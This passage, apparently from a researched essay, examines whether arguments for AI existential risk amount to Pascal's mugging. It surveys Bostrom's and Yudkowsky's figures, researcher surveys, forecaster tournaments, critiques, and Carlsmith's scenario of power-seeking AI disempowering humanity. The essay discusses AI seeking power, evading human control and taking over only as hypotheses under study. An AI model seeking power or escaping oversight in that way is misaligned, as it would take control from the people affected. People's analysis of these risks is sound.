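Readers then asked Yudkowsky where "tiny" begins. One wanted to know whether he would spend less on a 10% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth than a simple expected value calculation would recommend. Another explained that Yudkowsky meant to treat 10% and 1% as ordinary probabilities for an existential risk and one in 10,000 as effectively Pascalian. A third would call a worry Pascalian only when its probability was too small for anyone to state meaningfully, so he would not apply the word to a disaster that would happen only if a certain person won the lottery. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that 10% is much too high to leave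 out of a major strategic decision, but that he would be uncomfortable building his life around it and would usually drop a one-off 0.1%. By that standard he was far less willing to act on small probabilities than most of his critics supposed, and less willing than an airline is.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

The other main source of the argument was Nick Bostrom, who published his figures in academic papers that people could cite. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential, including through a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25%, and added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because of what is at stake. One per cent is not a Pascalian probability by anyone's standard in the 2013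 discussion, but Bostrom was already arguing in the way that would later cause trouble, by stating a substantial risk and adding that a much smaller one would also justify concern.

In the *Utilitas* article *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the stakes of delaying space settlement. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, so 10²³ people could be alive at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives. If computers simulated the minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

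Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, because extinction would lose everything while a delay would lose only a little. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. He concluded that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventually settling space, this will outweigh their effect on when it happens.

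His numbers don't fully support that last step. If we use the same billion years, a ten-year delay is as bad as a one-in-100-million increase in risk, so an action that took ten years longer and reduced the risk by less than that would not be worth it. Bostrom was also comparing safety with speed, and he was writing for people who count possible future lives as fully as present ones. But from this he derived the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" and told utilitarians to make it their priority "number one, two, three and four". Anyone who applied that maxim to a choice between malaria nets and AI research with a tiny enough chance of success would be making the argument that Matthews heard in 2015.

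Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority multiplied a tiny reduction in risk by a huge number of future lives. Its most cautious calculation leaves out space travel and simulated minds. It assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, who each live for a century, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸). The same paper gives the larger figure of 10⁵² lives, from which Matthews got his billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

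These tiny numbers are changes in risk, not estimates of the baseline risk, so critics were wrong to take the papers as an admission that an AI disaster is extremely unlikely. But the calculation does imply that a one in a hundred million chance of making a difference, or a far smaller one, can be better than saving lives for certain. Bostrom had good reason to know how this would look, because between the two papers he had published the dialogue in which Pascal accepts the same kind of multiplication and loses his wallet.

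### What readers remembered in 2015

At the end of 2015, some effective altruists argued about which of these arguments their movement had been using. Robert Wiblin, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had asked people to stop dismissing AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. He wrote in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015) that most people who do AI safety work think they have a real chance of affecting the outcome.

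One reader replied that the label might not defeat the whole cause, but was surely the right response to "Bostrom-style" arguments, which in this reader's experience were most of the arguments for working on existential risk. A defender of Wiblin's post thought journalists had misrepresented Bostrom, and said that Bostrom, when he asked him, denied putting the argument to the journalist that way. Others pointed out that *The New Yorker* had just printed the billionth-of-a-billionth calculation in a profile of Bostrom, and that it came from his own paper. People had also reported that he made a similar argument at that summer's effective altruism conference. According to EA Global's *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes* (2015), he spoke there about the opportunity costs of delayed technological development, the subject of the 2003 article.

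The defender then conceded that people had used the argument, Bostrom among them, although he thought Bostrom had written it up only for consideration. He denied that it was the main or best reason to do the work. The first reader was not persuaded. They had no opinion about what Bostrom had said, but had heard the argument in person from many of the AI risk advocates they had spoken to. Another participant had seen Yudkowsky explicitly disavow the argument in talks, but thought his disavowals wouldn't help much as long as the most respected academic on that side was making "Pascal-like arguments".

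One comment in Wiblin's defence explains how both sides could be right. The commenter guessed that Bostrom thought a collective effort on AI safety had more than a 1% chance of succeeding, and called the argument from tiny probabilities "a fallback position" for talking to someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. For example, an advocate might say the risk is 10%, and the listener might say it is more like one in a million. If the advocate replies that even one in a million would be enough, given the stakes, the listener may take this to mean that the probability doesn't matter, though the advocate doesn't believe the lower figure. The commenter advised against using the fallback. After the Baez interview, a LessWrong reader had similarly told Yudkowsky that to persuade people like Baez and Karnofsky, he would have to show that the risk was more likely than they believed and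 that a donation could make a difference. Otherwise, they would go on treating his case as a Pascal's mugging.

### Who used which argument

The people best known for warning about AI mostly claimed that the baseline risk was substantial. Bostrom said at least 25% for all existential risks together in 2002, and Yudkowsky said more than 10% for AI in 2011. Tiny probabilities appear in their work where they explain why preventing extinction matters more than other causes, and there both argued that a minute chance of success would be enough. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* therefore overstates the defence when it calls the criticism disingenuous and claims that no major AI safety advocate ever said that the danger's size makes its probability irrelevant. That claim seems true of the probability that dangerous AI will arrive, but Bostrom came very close to saying that the probability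 that anyone can help is irrelevant.

Their supporters were less careful, especially between about 2010 and 2015. Karnofsky heard the "even a chance" argument from the Singularity Institute's supporters, not its leaders. Matthews heard it from people at a conference, and Wiblin's reader heard it from advocates in person. These are all recollections, and nobody counted how often people used each version. But three hostile or sceptical listeners independently reported the same thing over about four years, and people on the other side confirmed it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which defends taking AI seriously, admits that "some very silly people" have reasoned this way about the long-term future. Its example is a one-in-a-sextillion chance of influencing the fate of septillions of beings, which gives an expected value of about a thousand lives per septillion.

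Advocates now tend to leave out the tiny numbers. The philosopher Richard Chappell's short, "ultra-minimal" case begins with a risk that is not negligible. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers dismiss the danger, he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk. The older habit of citing tiny probabilities still affects how people hear the case. A commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* suggested that people who make the Pascal's mugging charge in 2026 are reacting to advocates having emphasised the stakes much more than they argued for the risk.

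## How likely do AI researchers say a catastrophe is, and have their figures risen?

When Kruel questioned the Singularity Institute's claims in 2010, he asked why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky weren't worried enough to support it. It was a fair challenge, and neither side had good data on what ordinary researchers thought. Several groups have since surveyed them. In the longest-running series of surveys, the typical answer from 2016 to 2023 was a 5% chance of something like human extinction, and at the end of 2024 it was 10%. Over the same years, many more well-known researchers began to state a probability in public. That change is much larger than the rise in the survey answers, though people often treat the two as one trend.

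### Two early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half thought it negligible, most of the others thought it substantial and a few thought it overwhelming (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Michie's categories were words, so we can't tell how large a "substantial" risk was.

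Forty years later, Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Nick Bostrom asked for probabilities in a questionnaire sent out in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column of the table gives the average probability for the worst outcome.

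| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants at two 2012 conferences on human-level AI | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 18% |

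These figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9%, but the median, or middle answer, is 1%. Müller and Bostrom gave no medians for this question. The figures also apply only if the machines are built. Someone who answered 8% but saw only an even chance that anyone will ever build such a machine would put the overall risk at 4%.

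About two thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences. One of the events was about the impacts and risks of human-level AI, so its attendees were probably more worried than most. That kind of selection is a weaker explanation for the philosophy group's average of 18%, since many of its members were critical of big claims about progress in AI. The 6% and 8% figures are the better guide to what ordinary technical researchers thought at the time, but they come from only 55 people.

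### The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, so the sample depends much less on who the organisers know than if they chose the experts themselves.

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 of those invited replied, or about 21%. Grace and her colleagues used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked how likely its long-run effect on humanity was to fall into each of five categories, much like Müller and Bostrom's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers of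 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate survey from 2019. Its 296 respondents had presented at the same two conferences, and the team contacted some of the people from 2016 again. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, notes that the survey's median for an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, though the question was not identical. People who say that the figures have risen steadily since 2016 tend to leave this survey out.

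AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and got 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5%. Grace reported that 48% of those who answered this question gave a probability of at least 10%, while a quarter gave zero.

The 2022 survey also added questions that did not tell people to assume anything about high-level machines. One asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10%.

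In October 2023 AI Impacts widened its invitations to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and got replies from 2,778, or 15%. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. The medians were unchanged, at 5% for "extremely bad", 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and 10% for the version about losing control. A new version with a 100-year limit also had a median of 5%.

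*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. The highest share must come from the question about losing control, because only that question had a median of 10%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad.

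The two medians from the newer questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median for loss of control was higher, probably because the wording made a particular kind of disaster easier to picture. AI Impacts assigned each person one version of the question at random, so no individual contradicted themselves.

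### Did the worried researchers answer more often?

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics objected in articles such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and many suspected that researchers who fear AI are more willing to answer a survey about it.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have left in annoyance when extinction came up. Even if the least worried 5% of respondents had all dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

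The most useful check on whether worried researchers were more likely to take the survey is how much respondents had thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm. Only about 10% said the topic had been a particular interest of theirs, so roughly 10% of respondents at most work on AI safety.

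This is good evidence that the 5% figure was not driven by people who work on AI risk, but weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. AI Impacts found that women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often but gave higher risk figures, so the gaps in response don't all bias the results in the same direction.

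Another worry is that many respondents hadn't thought about the question at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Unfamiliarity with those ideas would make the survey figures too low if the ideas are sound, but wouldn't distort them if the ideas are mistaken. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

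### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

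The median probability given for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The table shows the answers to the question about any AI advance in each survey in the series, along with the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

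| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Even chance of machines that beat people at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled within about a year, but the mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people move from one round number to the next. The median of the combined answers was 10%, but it would have been lower if two in every hundred people had said 5% instead.

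Each survey also went to different people, and a smaller share of them replied in 2024. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. We don't know whether that made the figure higher or lower. The best reading is probably that researchers became slightly more worried between 2023 and 2024, after seven years in which the typical figure had not changed.

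Researchers' risk figures hardly changed, but their expectations about timing changed much more. In 2016 they thought machines better than people at everything were 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought 18 years. The main risk question has no deadline, so somebody who expects the same dangerous technology to arrive earlier has no reason to give a higher number.

### What the 10% covers

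Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view of researchers as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question AI Impacts asked also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some mentioned other bad outcomes in written comments.

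The question also doesn't tell respondents to assume that AI development continues, so some may have allowed for how governments and companies will react. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made this point about low forecasts, arguing that some must allow for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Forecasters who did this would put the baseline risk, without such reactions, higher than the figure they gave.

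A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything, and that a layperson has no consensus to defer to. He is right that there is no consensus on the number, but a large majority of the respondents agreed that the risk is not minuscule. Yudkowsky told Greg Egan in 2011 that AI should drop out of consideration if the odds were below 1%, and about three quarters of the respondents put them at 1% or higher.

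Researchers can take the risk seriously and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Researchers disagree about the pace of development too. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

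### Researchers who state a figure in public

Very few famous AI researchers gave a probability of extinction in public before 2023. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that we should take the warning seriously because many of the experts who signed it were independent of the industry.

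The sentence contains no number. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it as easily as someone who put it at 50%, so it is evidence that the signatories thought the danger was real, but not good evidence of how large they thought it was. It made the subject respectable, and individuals then gave their own figures.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. In September 2026 he agreed on BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A constant 10% risk per decade would come to about 27% over thirty years, somewhat above his earlier range. But he was accepting a figure that was already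 in the news, and he said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His more recent warnings are as stark but include no number. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models that could evade human control were "on the horizon". Dario Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Both of Amodei's outcomes are vaguer than extinction, and his second figure is the top of his earlier range.

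The people who have given figures more than once have not raised them much. Yudkowsky is an exception. In 2011 he told Egan that the odds were above 10%, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The great change is in how many people speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported him with the figure of more than 10% within a decade, which Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) set out to explain. Others joined in over the following weeks:

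- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
- Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without a date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
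- Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but told of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes.

Of these, only Williams's figure is clearly a baseline risk, since he said explicitly that it applies if nobody intervenes. Averaging the four figures, or comparing them with the survey medians, would be a mistake because each describes a different event over a different period.

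These people are also not a fair sample. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Researchers who put the risk at 0.1% have little reason to record a video about it, and newspapers have little reason to cover those who do.

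Some prominent researchers do say the probability is tiny, however. LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, has put it below 0.01% and considers a catastrophe less likely than a fatal asteroid. In 2026 TVW still counted him among those who think the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He thinks the bigger danger is that a few companies or governments will control the AI through which people get their information.

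In 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, including people who would not otherwise have made the news, how likely extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

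Reports also differ in what they mean by "catastrophe." In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. NDTV mentioned the result right after Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that everyone dies.

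By 2026, 10% had become the standard answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Language models learn from text that people write, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds very little to the researchers' own answers.

### Forecasters gave lower figures

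All the figures so far come from people who know AI, and experts on a danger may overrate it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues published the results in 2023. The table gives the median probabilities for events before 2100.

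| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants spent months discussing their reasons in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. Neither group's estimates moved far towards the other's.

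The experts' 3% is lower than the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, but the tournament question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The superforecasters' 0.38%, about one in 260, seriously challenges the claim that 10% is the informed view. It gives less support to the Pascal objection, because Bostrom's Pascal hands over his wallet for a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, which is tens of trillions of times smaller.

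Another result from the same research supports the objection much more strongly. Karger and his colleagues gave one group of people examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million. If researchers' percentages are that sensitive to how the question is asked, a "5%" might mean a probability close to the ones critics have in mind.

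AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe they were trying to write a tiny fraction. Grace knows of no replication of the effect. Her argument about whole numbers is persuasive for the median, but it doesn't show which form of the question produces more accurate answers.

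Forecasters have since become less cautious about the pace of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel from April and May 2026 that was asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, so the superforecasters, who had been more sceptical about extinction in 2022, now expected faster progress than the experts did. Someone can still expect both rapid progress and a low risk. In an article that September, summarised in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg called the institute's polling the best effort it knew of and concluded that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

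### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, but in 2016 he was directing money to the same cause. He was then running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs and that year made the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities.

In his 2016 essay, he explains that he had originally guessed AI experts had strong reasons for not being worried and simply didn't bother to set them out for outsiders. He thought one such reason might be the distinction between tools and agents, which he had pressed on the institute. Then he got to know people in AI and machine learning, saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the strong reasons he had assumed did not exist.

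The argument he gave up was reasonable for an outsider. If nearly everyone who understands a technology thinks a danger is absurd, a layperson should usually believe them. AI Impacts defends its surveys on the same ground. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey answers show that this is false, even if the exact percentages are rough guesses.

In 2016 Karnofsky put at least a 10% chance on "transformative" AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He called the 10% moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. In 2021 he raised his estimate to more than 10% within fifteen years and about 50% by 2060. These are estimates of when the technology will arrive, not p(doom). A catastrophe is less probable than the technology's arrival because the AI would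 also have to go wrong.

He also didn't adopt the reasoning he had rejected, since he already thought the wider cause was promising in 2012. He still had strong reservations about the institute's research when Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016.

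## Are these probability estimates good enough to answer the objection?

Probabilities of 5% or 10% are hard to call Pascalian, so once researchers began giving estimates like these, some critics changed their objection and now say the estimates have no basis. Matthews had already complained in 2015 that the numbers were made up, but he meant numbers like 10⁻¹⁷, which hardly anyone would mistake for a measurement. An invented 10% is easier to mistake for one, and it can justify drastic action even if we count only people alive today.

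Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against using these estimates in policy in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. They argue that if they told you there was an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, you would ask to see the evidence. They think people have forgotten to do this with AI.

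They limit the objection to public policy. A company or donor can act on a hunch. But a government that restricts people, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, owes them an explanation beyond a forecaster's guess of 10%.

### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with similar past cases, a theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

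Insurers estimate your risk of a car accident from how often similar drivers have accidents. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. For AI, people have tried three reference classes: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn much from any of these about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

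Theory can sometimes help us estimate the probability of something nobody has observed. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but they can estimate how often one happens by extrapolating from the thousands of smaller impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to giving probabilities to unprecedented events, but they argue that AI has no equivalent of the asteroid calculation. The closest is an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, which people use to guess when machines will match us, but it doesn't address whether we could control them.

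The remaining evidence is the forecasters' track records, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction. Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, both standard ways of grading predictions.

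These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, they would differ only on the one in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%. On the same assumptions, roughly a hundred thousand questions would then be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score, but nobody has answered that many either. A forecaster who never went below 10% would fall behind after about a thousand. So track records probably can't show us who is right between 1% and one in a million. They are better for identifying someone who says 10% about everything unlikely, at least on subjects where we see the outcome.

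Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a way to signal membership in the AI safety community. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. (That incentive is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty.) Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters could also have reasons to guess too low, but find those less persuasive and set them aside.

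Near the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor bring up Pascal and write that the argument from astronomical stakes has a powerful hold on the AI safety community. But their own objection doesn't depend on that argument. They say that even if we count only billions of deaths, a 1% risk would justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They object that nobody has given policymakers a good reason to believe the 1% estimate.

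Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* develops this advice. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy, and favours making society more resilient over restricting the technology.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Some estimates come with explicit reasoning. The best-known example is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He worries that machines that plan well and have the wrong goals would try to take power from us, because power is useful for almost any goal. He splits this concern into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

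Other people have filled in the same form. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six claims to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their final medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks catastrophe is the likeliest outcome, gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

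| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
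| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

In Carlsmith's column, the technology has a 65% chance of arriving, and the chance that it arrives and people also have strong reasons to build it is 52% (65% × 80%). The third premise brings this down to 21%, the fourth to 14%, the fifth to 5.4% and the last to 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters of this kind that don't fit the premises exactly. His low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

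The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their estimates for the first four multiply to about a 10% chance that AI will seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with his 14%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what would happen next. They thought it very unlikely that such a disaster would grow into a loss of human control, and they doubted that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith says is largely a question of ethics. Replacing only their estimate for the fifth premise with his would raise their overall estimate from 0.2% to 1.7%.

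The eighteen inputs still aren't measurements, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call them all guesses. But a reader can see which guesses matter and argue about those, which isn't possible with a p(doom) given on its own.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised the step in the argument where the machines start to seek power. He observes that almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, could better reach its goals if it controlled more resources, but it doesn't follow that the agent is inclined to disempower humanity. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with mathematical theorems about when artificial agents will seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, Carlsmith's probabilities for the third and fourth premises may be much too high. Because the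 probabilities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts the total to a tenth.

Carlsmith had doubts of his own. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about AI than most people.

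### How the number of steps changes the answer

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct as long as each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way, and their estimates can be too high or too low.

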